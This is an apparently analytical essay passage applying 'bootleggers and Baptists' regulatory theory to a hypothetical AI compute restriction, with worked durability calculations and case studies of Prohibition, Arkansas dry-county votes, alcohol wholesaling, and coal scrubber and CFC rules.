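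Those who profit from a restriction need not cooperate with those who support it on moral grounds. The 2014 book by Adam Smith (a modern economist) and Yandle, also called *Bootleggers and Baptists*, distinguishes four arrangements, which the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) summarises. Beneficiaries may act covertly by adopting the moral language themselves. The two sides may pursue the same rule separately. They may cooperate, with beneficiaries supporting the moral groups. Or the government may coordinate the whole coalition. A chip firm that talks about national security could be acting covertly, while a firm that funds a security think tank is cooperating.

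These arrangements probably fail in different ways, although Smith and Yandle's categories don't establish this. Partners who never coordinated have no promises to break, but neither will warn the other before accepting a compromise. A moral group that depends on a beneficiary's money may disappear if the funding ends. A coalition that a president assembled may break up after that president leaves office.

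### What is a lasting rule worth?

A company will spend more to win a rule if it expects the rule to last. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, start from the fact that no Congress can bind the next. An industry that has won a favourable law with votes and campaign money has no contract to enforce if a later Congress repeals it, so it will offer more for a law that is harder to repeal.

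The value of the owners' $2 billion a year depends on two rates. One is the discount rate, *r*, which reflects the fact that money next year is worth less than money now. The other is the yearly chance of repeal, *q*. Suppose the owners receive each payment at the end of the year, are sure of the first one, and face the same chance of repeal every year after that. The present value of the rent *R* is then

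*V* = *R* / (*r* + *q*)

With a 10% discount rate and no chance of repeal, the limit would be worth $20 billion to the owners. A 5% yearly chance of repeal reduces this to about $13.3 billion, and a 25% chance reduces it to $5.7 billion. If the limit were certain to end after a year, it would be worth only $1.8 billion. Landes and Posner's formula applies the risk of repeal from the first year, which would lower the $13.3 billion to $12.7 billion and the $5.7 billion to $4.3 billion.

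The owners would therefore gain about $7.6 billion from any change that cut the yearly chance of repeal from 25% to 5%, even if the limit stayed as strict as before. They might want the limit written into a statute, or continued without an annual vote. Safety supporters often want the same things, so we can't tell from a request for permanence which motive is behind it.

A rule that needs new funding every year is worth less to its beneficiaries, because they have to win support for it again each time. Landes and Posner give the example of Prohibition, which had a constitutional amendment behind it but needed a huge enforcement effort that later Congresses would not fund. A compute restriction that relied on thousands of inspectors would have the same weakness. A ban on building permits would be much cheaper to enforce, since a new data centre is hard to hide.

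Landes and Posner also argued that independent courts make laws more durable, because judges who do not answer to the current Congress will enforce an old bargain as its makers understood it. This part of their theory is more doubtful. The Supreme Court had struck down only 97 of more than 38,000 public acts by 1972, but Landes and Posner's statistical attempts to explain when it did so were mostly inconclusive. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994) object that the theory ignores how hard it would be for legislators and judges to organise such an arrangement. In India, according to *Independent Judiciary and Rent Seeking*, independent courts blocked transfers to favoured groups until Parliament exempted a list of laws from their review. These objections do not affect the formula for *V*, which works with any estimate of *q*, whether the danger comes from judges or from Congress.

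### Does the rule need both partners?

The chance of repeal depends partly on how many supporters have to stay active. Suppose a restriction has a safety partner and an economic partner, and each has a 0.2 chance of being inactive in any year. A partner may be inactive because it has run out of money, lost its allies in Congress or turned to another issue. Each year, opponents try to repeal the restriction, and they succeed if its defence fails.

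If two partners each have an independent 0.2 chance of being inactive in any year, and either can protect the restriction alone, it falls only when both are inactive. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a year, so the restriction lasts ten years with probability 0.96^10, or about 0.66. If it needs both partners, it survives each year with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and lasts ten years with probability 0.64^10, or about 0.01. If there were only one partner, who could protect it alone, the ten-year probability would be 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

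A mixed coalition can make a restriction much more durable or much more fragile than a single supporter could. A statute with no expiry date tends to be more durable, because one partner with allies on the relevant committee may be able to block repeal. A rule that Congress must renew or fund every year is more likely to be fragile if neither partner can assemble a majority alone.

The calculation is correct only if the partners' risks of being inactive are independent. But a single election could remove both partners' allies, particularly if those allies all belong to one party. Suppose such a shock has a 0.1 chance of happening each year, and that in other years each partner has about a 0.11 chance of being inactive for its own reasons. Each partner's total risk is still 0.2, but both are now much more likely to be inactive at the same time.

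| How the partners' risks are related | Ten-year survival if either partner is enough | Ten-year survival if the rule needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Half of each partner's risk comes from a shared shock | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| All of it comes from a shared shock | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the risk is fully shared, two partners are no better than one. A restriction that needs both partners does slightly better when the risk is shared, because their bad years coincide, but its prospects are still poor.

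We can use the same probabilities to estimate what the alliance is worth to the four owners. If they defend the building limit alone, it has a 20% yearly chance of repeal and is worth $6.7 billion to them. An independent safety partner who could also protect it would cut that chance to 4% and raise the value to $14.3 billion. If half of the risk were common to both partners, the value would be only $9.5 billion. Beneficiaries therefore have good reason to support moral campaigners, especially those with different political allies. This gives safety supporters bargaining power if the owners can't easily find another moral partner.

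The exact figures are not very reliable, because a campaign that loses its main funder one year seldom recovers by the next, and opponents do not attack every year. An analyst can still usefully ask whether either partner could block repeal alone, and what single event would disable both.

### Why do rules outlive the reasons for them?

Beneficiaries often value a rule more after it passes than before. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1999) explains that people invest to take advantage of a policy, and that these investments increase what they would pay to keep it. Suppose a law requires independent tests of exported chips. A laboratory could earn $50 million from the tests, but would first have to buy $30 million of specialised equipment. Before the law passes, the laboratory would pay at most $20 million to get it. Once it has bought the equipment, which has no other use, repeal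 would cost it the full $50 million.

A government may therefore find it hard to end a temporary measure, even one it would not introduce again. The effect is weaker if everyone expects the measure to lapse, because the laboratory then won't buy the equipment. Opponents also adapt. A developer that can't build at home may build abroad, and after a few years may no longer care much about repeal.

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) shows that rules can also persist because people don't know how they would fare without them. Voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them. Suppose 100 firms vote on whether to lift the building limit. Forty know that they would gain $5 million each. The other 60 know that 20 of them would gain $5 million each and 40 would lose $4 million each, but not which ones. On average, each of the 60 expects to lose $1 million, so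 they vote to keep the limit. Yet lifting it would have benefited 60 of the 100 firms and produced a net gain of $140 million.

If a government lifted the limit anyway, the 60 firms that gained would find out who they were and would then oppose bringing it back. Uncertainty about who gains favors the status quo, so it makes an existing compute restriction harder to remove and a new one harder to introduce.

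### Objections to the theory

Critics complain that an economist can fit this kind of theory to any outcome, explaining a rule's survival by the strength of its coalition and its end by some shock that weakened the coalition. Airlines are a difficult case for the theory. Stigler noted in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk airline since 1938, yet Congress deregulated the industry seven years later. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised*, argued that such reforms called for a re-examination of the theories. Yandle attributes airline deregulation to energy prices, the use of equipment, population shifts, new aircraft and published research. All five may have mattered, but an explanation with so many causes for one event is hard to disprove.

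The remedy is to make predictions before the result is known. Stigler's work on trucks shows that this is possible, but his test of when states began to license occupations such as barbers and nurses, in the same article, was less successful. Larger and more urban occupations should have won licences earlier, but more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant. A retrospective on ProMarket, a website on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Its main example is the claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". For a compute restriction, an analyst could write down in advance which firms should support each amendment and what would make them change sides. If most of the predictions fail, the analyst has misunderstood the coalition.

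Motives are also hard to observe. Noll and Owen write in *What makes reform happen* that participants in regulation typically present their self-interest in the language of equity and efficiency. But people who profit from a restriction can still be sincere, since the owner of a data centre can also be truly frightened of AI. It is therefore better to rely less on motives. Offering supporters the same limit without the rent shows what they will accept, whatever they believe. Spending records also help. Elections in Arkansas over whether counties should allow alcohol sales provide an unusually direct test because campaigns had to disclose their donors.

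The most serious objection is that laws can pass because of people's ideas and feelings, even if nobody profits. Smith and Yandle compare a moral appeal with no hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, replies with the example of laws against raising prices after natural disasters. Local shops might fear outside competition, but the laws would limit their own prices too. Politicians pass them because voters detest profiteers and would punish anyone who seemed to defend them. Lee is right, and the same applies to compute, since enough angry residents could stop a data centre even if no company stood to gain.

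Lee's example also fits what Yandle wrote about details. A New York law of this kind prohibited an "unconscionably excessive price", and Lee says such laws are enforced arbitrarily because nobody can say exactly what they forbid. Perhaps no one had enough money at stake to insist on a precise number. Public anger may be enough to pass a compute restriction, but setting a technical threshold and keeping it up to date takes years of dull work that few voters will follow.

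Yandle accepted that ideas matter, and credited individual reformers at the airline, trucking and trade agencies with making "a very great difference". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by a former official, found that the winning arguments varied dramatically between administrations, and that companies which favoured less regulation in general often resisted particular cuts. A restriction may therefore need a new public justification every few years, even if the same companies keep benefiting from it. If officials switch from arguments about catastrophe to arguments about China, the companies that gain may be little affected, but the safety supporters will lose much of their influence over the rule's purpose.

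The fact that someone gains from a restriction is not an argument for repealing it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from evidence of political distortion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. If the building limit reduced the risk of catastrophe, a safety supporter might reasonably think it worth $2 billion a year in rent.

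## Whether the partners will stay together: alcohol laws

National Prohibition ended in December 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect, even though the Eighteenth Amendment had put the ban on making and selling alcohol into the US Constitution. Repeal required two thirds of both houses of Congress and 36 of the 48 states, so the ban's supporters could have blocked it by holding 13 states. Legislators could change the ordinary state laws that replaced Prohibition by a simple majority, yet many of those laws are still in force more than 90 years later. Part of the explanation is that Prohibition's supporters lost their partners, while the later laws created new ones.

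### How the drys won

The American temperance movement began in the early nineteenth century among physicians, ministers and large employers who worried about drunken workers and servants. Its supporters, later known as "drys", blamed alcohol for poverty, crime, insanity and violence, and expected abstinence to cure them. Levine and Reinarman (1991), in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, credit the Anti-Saloon League with turning this opposition to alcohol into law. The League hired lawyers to write bills and organisers to raise money. It supported any candidate who would vote as it directed on liquor, regardless of party or other beliefs.

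After the League endorsed a constitutional ban in 1913, a growing number of large corporations joined the Protestant churches in supporting it. The churches had moral reasons, while many employers hoped for more disciplined workers. The First World War brought in patriots. Most brewers were of German descent, and according to the Tax Foundation, the League used this to present drinking as anti-American.

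The coalition still had to overcome the federal government's reliance on liquor taxes. Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition*, calculate that these taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue for several decades before the war. The income tax, introduced in 1913, offered a replacement, growing from about 16% of federal revenue in 1916 to almost two thirds in 1918. In October 1917 Congress passed a war tax that it expected to raise $2.5 billion a year, and two months later it sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states. Boudreaux and Pritchard conclude that Congress voted for the ban once it could afford to lose the liquor revenue.

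This is hard to prove because the war brought the tax increase and the anti-German feeling at about the same time. But the Tax Foundation also reports that the drys thought an income tax was the only way to get a ban, which is better evidence than the timing alone.

### Why repeal came in 1933

The Depression reversed the Treasury's position. Income tax receipts, adjusted for prices, fell by 60% between 1930 and 1933. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for the repeal of Prohibition to raise "a proper and needed revenue". A leader of the repeal campaign in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would not have happened "for at least ten years". Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% in 1936.

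Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that public opinion had turned against the ban, and they don't claim that revenue was the only cause of its repeal. Their best argument is that unpopularity seldom gets a law repealed. Several states kept laws against adultery for decades after everyone stopped enforcing them. Congress could likewise have satisfied drinkers by refusing to pay for enforcement. But it could not openly tax a trade that the Constitution prohibited, so it had to legalise alcohol to get the money. A government that earns revenue from chip sales to China has a similar reason to prefer a taxed trade to a ban.

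Levine and Reinarman put more weight on rich people changing sides. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had supported Prohibition, but came to fear that open violation of it was weakening respect for all other laws, including property law. By the early 1930s there were food riots in many cities, and some wealthy people had machine guns on their roofs. Pierre du Pont and other business leaders ran the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, which had taken over the repeal campaign in 1926.

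Business support was thus already weakening three years before the Depression began, while income tax receipts were healthy, so the revenue shortage can't explain the whole collapse, though it does explain why Congress acted when it did. Some of the motives also overlapped, since the du Ponts and union leaders both hoped that liquor taxes would hold down income taxes. Union members did better out of repeal than the du Ponts. From 1934, effective income tax rates fell for people with net incomes of up to $20,000, but not for the very rich.

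Prohibition also had real bootleggers, but they were poor allies. Large gangs dominated the trade in Chicago and a few other cities, but most producers and smugglers elsewhere were small. Thousands of small illegal businesses would have struggled to organise, and few politicians could have defended them in public. California grape growers operated legally and gained from the demand for home-made wine, but their interest was small compared with the Treasury's. Yandle expected that it would take an outside shock to break coalitions like this one. The Depression was such a shock, although his list of such shocks does not include a government running short of money.

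### How much less people drank

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed to 60–70% within several years. Consumption just after repeal was virtually the same as in the last years of the ban.

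Levine and Reinarman report a similar pattern, using figures from other sources. Americans aged 15 and over drank an average of 2.4 gallons of pure alcohol in 1915, and 1.5 gallons in both 1930 and 1935. On either set of figures, when Prohibition ended people were still drinking about a third less than before it, but they drank about as little at first under regulated sales. The Depression probably reduced drinking both before and after repeal, since many people had less money.

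Later research suggests that the ban itself had a smaller effect. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimates that constitutional Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10–20%, and that earlier state bans had hardly any effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that the national ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

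The ban also changed what people drank. According to a 1932 study that Levine and Reinarman cite, beer consumption per person was about 70% lower in 1927–1930 than in 1911–1914, but wine consumption was 65% higher and spirits 10% higher. Beer needs large tanks and trucks, while a gallon of spirits can hold up to 15 times as much alcohol as a gallon of beer and is much easier to hide.

### Who paid to keep Arkansas counties dry

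Yandle's own example, the Sunday closing law, has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague, writes in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* that the story came from Yandle's childhood in Georgia, where he heard that bootleggers supported the churches' campaigns. The 1983 article mentioned this history only in passing. The laws' safety benefits are also doubtful. The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites research by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel which found that fatal road accidents changed little in states that repealed the laws. The laws may still have given churchgoers the quiet Sunday they wanted.

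Arkansas has much better records. In the 1940s, many of its counties voted to ban alcohol sales, and liquor stores just across the county line have profited ever since. *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* (Horpedahl, 2020) examines attempts to end these bans. Since 1993, a petition has needed signatures from 38% of a county's registered voters to put the question on the ballot. Only ten of the 21 countywide attempts to legalise sales reached the ballot, and all ten passed.

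Opponents therefore had to stop the petition, because by election day they had almost certainly lost. Horpedahl's journal article, *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, uses the reports that campaigns must file on their donors. A later account by Horpedahl for the Cato Institute gives these figures:

| County and year | Money raised against legal sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | Under $2,000, by a committee that a Baptist church organised | Legalised |
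| Sharp, 2008 | $56,000 from liquor sellers; $18,000 by a church committee | Kept off the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | $11,000 from churches; nothing from liquor sellers | Legalised |
| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 from liquor stores | Kept off the ballot |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 from liquor stores | Kept off the ballot |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 from liquor sellers | Legalised |
| Johnson, 2016 | Over $300,000, mostly from liquor sellers | Kept off the ballot |

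Sharp County comes closest to an experiment. In 2008 the two committees spent 94.5% of their combined budgets on legal fees, and the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the liquor sellers did not take part. The churches lost that year, after spending more than three quarters of their money on advertising and nothing on lawyers.

Governing, a magazine on state and local government, reported that Walmart, grocers and convenience stores supported legalizing alcohol sales in these contests, while liquor dealers near the borders of dry counties opposed it. In Saline County, supporters raised more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart. A measure to legalize sales across Arkansas failed in 2014. Its opponents had raised about $2.4 million and its supporters $0.6 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative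 (2014)*.

Churches and liquor sellers seldom coordinated openly. In Sharp County they filed separate lawsuits, and the church group was annoyed when the courts merged them. One of its members told a newspaper that taking alcohol money was "always out of the question". But a pastor in Jacksonville formed an alliance with nearby liquor stores after failing to raise money from local churches. In Craighead County, liquor stores paid for all of the official opposition, but a local television station interviewed the director of a religious group. Churches could also help without spending anything. A pastor in Newton County announced that the church would display the names of everyone who signed the petition, supposedly so that people could check for forgeries.

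Horpedahl concludes that churches alone often fail, while churches and liquor sellers together usually succeed. The figures support this, but liquor sellers may have spent most where they already expected to win. The study also can't show that liquor sellers needed the churches, because churches opposed legal sales almost everywhere and there is no clear case of liquor sellers acting alone. In Sharp County, where lawyers decided the outcome, a respectable ally may have made little difference.

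Horpedahl goes further and argues that a coalition funded largely from outside, rather than the counties' own citizens, was keeping these counties dry. That claim is too strong, because the ten successful petitions show what voters wanted only in those ten counties. Some of the other petitions may have failed because fewer people wanted to sign. No one knows why Sharp County's liquor sellers gave up in 2012, which Horpedahl admits is a puzzle. The churches wanted the same thing in both years, but they could not rely on a partner with different reasons for taking part.

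### What replaced the ban

When national Prohibition ended, most states had little experience of regulating alcohol. *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), a report by Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott that Rockefeller paid for, recommended that states run their own shops for spirits, wine and strong beer. Fosdick and Scott warned that private sellers would push people to drink more and buy political influence. For states that wanted private sellers anyway, they proposed licences and a ban on "tied houses", bars that a brewer or distiller owned or controlled. By one drafter's estimate, 15 states copied the model law for state shops almost word for word, and many more used the licensing version.

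Many states now have a three-tier system, in which producers sell to wholesalers, wholesalers sell to retailers, and no company may own a significant share of a business in another tier. The Treasury Department's *Competition in the Markets for Beer, Wine, and Spirits* (2022) lists several original aims: easier tax collection, fewer sales to minors, keeping out organised crime, and in some cases less drinking through higher prices.

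The system guarantees wholesalers a place in most sales, and states have added laws that protect individual wholesalers. Almost every state has a franchise law for beer, which typically prevents a brewer from dropping a wholesaler without good cause. In Virginia, the brewer must give 90 days' notice, the wholesaler usually has 60 days to fix the problem, and the brewer has to prove its case if they disagree. Many states also require exclusive territories, so a shop can buy a given brand from only one wholesaler.

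More than a dozen states make wholesalers publish their prices, and most of these states also make them hold those prices for a fixed period. These "post-and-hold" laws discourage price cuts because competitors can see and match a lower price. One study that the Treasury cites estimated that the laws could cost beer drinkers between $147 million and $478 million.

Legislators wrote the franchise laws assuming that wholesalers needed protection from powerful producers, but some wholesalers are now very large themselves. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission settled a price-discrimination case against Southern Glazer's, the largest American distributor of wine and spirits. The settlement adds oversight but may not stop the pricing that led to the lawsuit, according to *FTC Settlement With Southern Glazer's A 'Narrow' Fix For Price Discrimination* (Salniker, 2026).

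### Why wholesalers still defend it

Wholesalers would lose customers and income if producers could easily sell directly to shops or drinkers, so direct shipping of wine has become a long-running fight. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against states that discriminated against out-of-state wineries, 39 states let those wineries ship to their residents. Only 14 states and Washington, DC, gave out-of-state wine shops the same right (Fleishman 2019), and wholesalers lobbied hard for a crackdown on illegal shipments.

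Wholesalers also have partners with other motives. Some public-health groups told the Treasury that they wanted to strengthen the three-tier system, arguing that looser rules had led to aggressive marketing and heavier drinking. WSWA (2022), the trade group for wine and spirits wholesalers, welcomed the Treasury's report as support for a strong, independent wholesale tier, although the report had suggested that states consider whether the system's benefits outweigh its costs to competition.

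Courts have not always required proof of those benefits. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not fully examine the evidence before letting Arizona keep out-of-state wine shops from shipping to its residents. It relied partly on a Supreme Court description of the three-tier system as "unquestionably legitimate". Libation Law Blog's *Day v. Henry* (2026) traces the phrase to a 1990 case about reporting and labelling rules for liquor sent to military bases. The challengers' *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026) counted a 4-to-3 split among appeals courts over whether states need evidence that such rules promote health or safety. On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Arizona case and a similar one from Indiana, according to Libation Law Blog's *The Sky Did Not Fall* (2026). The refusal left the rules in force, but it doesn't mean that the justices approved of them.

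### Does it still reduce drinking?

The best evidence for the system comes from its first decades. Levine and Reinarman find that drinking did not return to its 1915 level until about 1970, even though regulators paid little attention to public health. Miron and Zwiebel date the recovery to within about a decade of repeal. Even if the later date is right, the wholesale tier may have contributed little to the delay, because states also introduced licences, closing hours and taxes, and the Depression and the Second World War held drinking down.

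Evidence on the pricing rules is mixed. James Cooper and Joshua Wright, whose work the Treasury cites, found that people in states with post-and-hold laws drank 2–8% less. Henry Saffer and Markus Gehrsitz did not find that the laws raised prices, and concluded that taxes were more effective. Bans on tied houses may even increase drinking, because they can weaken monopolies and so lower prices.

The Treasury points out that if states want to reduce drinking through higher prices, they could raise alcohol taxes and keep the money for the public. This applies the test of finding an equivalent rule without the rent. A temperance supporter should be happy with a tax that raises prices by the same amount, but a wholesaler would lose the extra profit.

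The exceptions are also hard to reconcile with temperance. Ohio lets wineries ship up to 288 bottles a year directly to each household, according to a Sixth Circuit opinion, but bars out-of-state shops from shipping. Ohio defends the difference partly by arguing that its officials can inspect in-state shops. That may be a reasonable argument about law enforcement, but a household that can already receive 288 bottles a year faces little limit on its drinking.

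### Did voters simply prefer the milder rule?

Wholesalers may deserve less credit for the system's long life than this history suggests. By the early 1930s about half of American adults drank, and Prohibition was meant to stop all of them. The later rules let them drink, and Levine and Reinarman note that most customers hardly notice the restrictions. Places with strong dry majorities could often keep their own bans. In 1973, 545 of the country's 3,073 counties still prohibited all sales of spirits. The system gave both drinkers and local drys most of what they wanted, so it would probably have outlasted Prohibition even without wholesalers.

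This convincingly explains why regulated sales replaced the ban and why no serious movement has tried to bring the ban back, but it is much less convincing for the franchise laws. Few beer drinkers know how hard it is for a brewer to change wholesalers, so the laws' survival is little evidence of what drinkers want. Drinkers also have no obvious reason to want deliveries from distant wineries but not from distant shops. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare voters' and legislators' choices on the same rule. *Policy Decentralization in the Post-Prohibition Era* (Arnold and Sieg, 2023) has data on both kinds of vote on liquor policy after repeal, but voters rarely get a direct say on something as obscure as a wholesaler's contract.

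A single national campaign could end Prohibition, but anyone who wants to abolish the three-tier system has to campaign state by state. That would make the system durable even if wholesalers were only moderately powerful.

Voters probably set the limits on alcohol laws, since they would not tolerate a ban for long but would accept a good deal of regulation. Within those limits, wholesalers had the strongest reason to care which rules survived. They do not support temperance in general. Levine and Reinarman report that the alcohol industry usually fiercely opposes state proposals to add public-health aims to alcohol regulation.

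## Who writes the details: pollution laws

Companies can profit from pollution laws, much as alcohol wholesalers profit from state rules on selling alcohol whether or not those rules reduce drinking. In 1977, producers of high-sulphur coal helped American environmentalists win a clean-air law that pushed new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. This protected the market for the producers' coal. Ten years later DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported a treaty to limit them. The treaty worked far better than the coal rule, partly because DuPont could make money as the pollution fell.

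### Two ways to burn cleaner coal

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and contributes to acid rain. A power plant can emit less of it by buying coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the boiler's exhaust. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) report in *Still your grandfather's boiler* that scrubbers remove 50% to 98% of the gas. They cite government estimates of $25 million to $150 million to install one on a 100-megawatt boiler, plus up to $2 million a year to run it.

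Suppose a coal would release *S* pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat if nobody treated it, and a scrubber removes a fraction *r* of the gas. The plant then emits

*E* = *S*(1 − *r*)

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from the fuel. A typical high-sulphur coal from the Midwest produced 6.6 pounds, so a plant that burned it needed a scrubber that removed at least 82% of the gas. Some western coal produced 0.8 pounds and met the limit without a scrubber.

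Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana therefore began to import western coal, which hurt eastern mines and miners. A lower limit would have sped up the change. But if the law made every new plant remove a set percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal it burned, every new plant would need a scrubber. A Midwestern utility that had already paid for a scrubber would have little reason to also pay for coal's long train journey from the West.

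### Clean air and dirty coal

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School traced the politics of this idea in a 1980 article, which the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act* summarises. When Congress considered amending the law in 1976 and 1977, it had to decide whether to lower the limit and whether to require scrubbers.

| | Scrubbers optional | Scrubbers required |
|---|---|---|
| Limit stays at 1.2 pounds | Environmentalists and eastern coal opposed it | Environmentalists and eastern coal settled on it |
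| Limit falls | Eastern coal opposed it | Environmentalists liked it best; eastern coal and utilities opposed it |

Eastern coal producers wanted compulsory scrubbers, but they would not accept a lower emissions limit even if it came with them. The lower limit would have made the air cleaner.

Environmentalists had better reasons for wanting scrubbers than this alliance suggests. Utilities had proposed controls that they would switch on only when pollution was at its worst, which would have been hard to monitor. Western plants already burned low-sulphur coal because it was cheap and close by, so compulsory scrubbers would keep pollution in the West's clean air well below the legal limit. Ackerman and Hassler accept that the requirement made sense in the West but think it backfired badly in the Midwest, where dirty coal was cheaper.

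Environmental groups took up the coal producers' case to a surprising extent. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulphur coal was "having a hard time getting a market". The Natural Resources Defense Council's representative objected that trains carrying western coal used a lot of oil. The United Mine Workers lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition, and Congress added a clause to protect "locally available coal". A Kentucky coal company challenged that clause in court, but Judge Hermansdorfer (1979) ruled that Congress may protect some local industries at the expense of others if it has a rational reason.

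The alliance accepted vaguer wording in the law rather than ask for a vote on an amendment that plainly required scrubbers. Meanwhile, House staff filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal. Agencies and courts often consult such reports to work out what Congress meant. Ackerman and Hassler warn that interested groups can use these reports to establish a reading that would have lost an open vote.

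### What the scrubber rule cost

Ackerman and Hassler expected the rule to cost consumers tens of billions of dollars more than necessary and to make the air worse in many populous areas. Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former one, replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* that most of the criticism applied to a 1978 proposal rather than the final rule. The proposal would have required every new plant to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide. The final rule of 1979 let plants that burned low-sulphur coal remove as little as 70%, so they could use a cheaper "dry" scrubber.

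This concession made a large difference to costs and to Midwestern emissions. Smith and Randle put the capital cost of the 1979 rule at $48 billion between 1983 and 2000, compared with $82 billion for the 1978 proposal and $40 billion for the 1971 limit it replaced. They also cited projections that the 1979 rule would cut 1995 emissions by about 3.4 million tons, or 14%, compared with the 1971 limit. In the Midwest, emissions would have risen by 171,000 tons under the 1978 proposal but would fall by 186,000 tons under the final rule.

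The fairest comparison for the final rule is a lower emissions limit that left utilities free to choose their method. Smith and Randle report that the EPA's analysis found the two options cost almost the same and differed in emissions by less than the model's margin of error. If that is right, Ackerman and Hassler exaggerated how much the final rule wasted. But the estimate assumed that dry scrubbers would be as cheap as engineers hoped, when utilities had only begun to build three full-scale plants with them. If dry scrubbers had cost as much as the older kind, emissions in the Midwest would have risen slightly.

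Smith and Randle's figures also show why a single method suited some plants much better than others. Removing a ton of sulphur dioxide cost about $333 at a plant that burned high-sulphur Midwestern coal. The cleanest western coal had so little sulphur to remove that each ton cost about $1,504 with a dry scrubber and $2,000 with a wet one.

Supporters of scrubbers had a good argument that had nothing to do with coal jobs. Low-sulphur coal typically cost 20% more, so a utility that relied on it could save money every day by secretly burning dirtier coal. Most of a scrubber's cost is in building it, so a utility that already has one saves relatively little by turning it off. Officials told Smith and Randle that utilities with scrubbers made conscientious efforts to comply. A federal appeals court upheld the 1979 rule in April 1981, after environmentalists had challenged it as too lax and utilities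 as too strict.

### The old plants that did not retire

The rule applied only to new plants and to old ones whose owners substantially modified them. Yandle lists tougher standards for new plants among the signs of a coalition of moralists and profiteers, because such standards give existing producers a cartel-like advantage. Coal companies were only part of this coalition. Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, adds the declining industrial regions of the Northeast and Midwest, which wanted protection from faster-growing places where companies were more likely to build new factories.

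Ackerman and Hassler predicted that utilities would respond by running their old plants longer, according to Reason's *Political Pollution*. Congress had expected those plants to close on their own, because people then thought a plant's ordinary economic life was about 30 years. Yet more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with those under the rule, controlling for differences in boiler characteristics and state law. Exemption added about 800 hours of operation a year and raised a boiler's chance of staying in service another year by 1.5 percentage points. The exempt boilers they studied emitted 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998. They estimate that without the exemption, emissions would have been 1.6 million tons lower, avoiding $65 billion of damage that year. This evidence is much stronger than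 the 1980 forecasts because it is based on what owners did.

Some of this harm would have occurred without the preference for scrubbers. Any expensive standard that applied only to new plants would have given owners a reason to keep old ones, even a lower emissions limit that let them choose how to meet it. The scrubber requirement made the problem worse to the extent that it made new plants more expensive than they needed to be.

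### A price on sulphur

In 1990 Congress brought the old plants under a national cap on sulphur dioxide, and each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted. A utility could install scrubbers, switch to low-sulphur coal, run its dirtiest boilers less or buy permits from a utility that had cut its emissions more than required. Scrubber makers now had to compete with suppliers of low-sulphur coal.

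Congress gave existing plants free permits based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987, and owners kept receiving the permits even after they closed a plant. This compensated owners without rewarding them for keeping old boilers running, so Bialek and colleagues think the free permits probably didn't affect decisions about retirement.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) judge in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the system performed well. Much of the saving came from the earlier deregulation of railways, which made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from the West. Switching to this coal, which the alliance of 1977 had worked to block, turned out to be one of the cheapest ways to clean the air.

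Congress kept the scrubber rule for new plants and required them to hold tradable permits as well. Trading was a cheaper method, but that did not make the market durable. Court decisions and the regulations that followed them led to its collapse, and permit prices, which had once reached $860 a ton, fell as low as one cent.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s as safer refrigerants than ammonia. In the 1970s, scientists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, DuPont argued that regulators should wait for more research, because any damage would be gradual and the answers would come fairly soon. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

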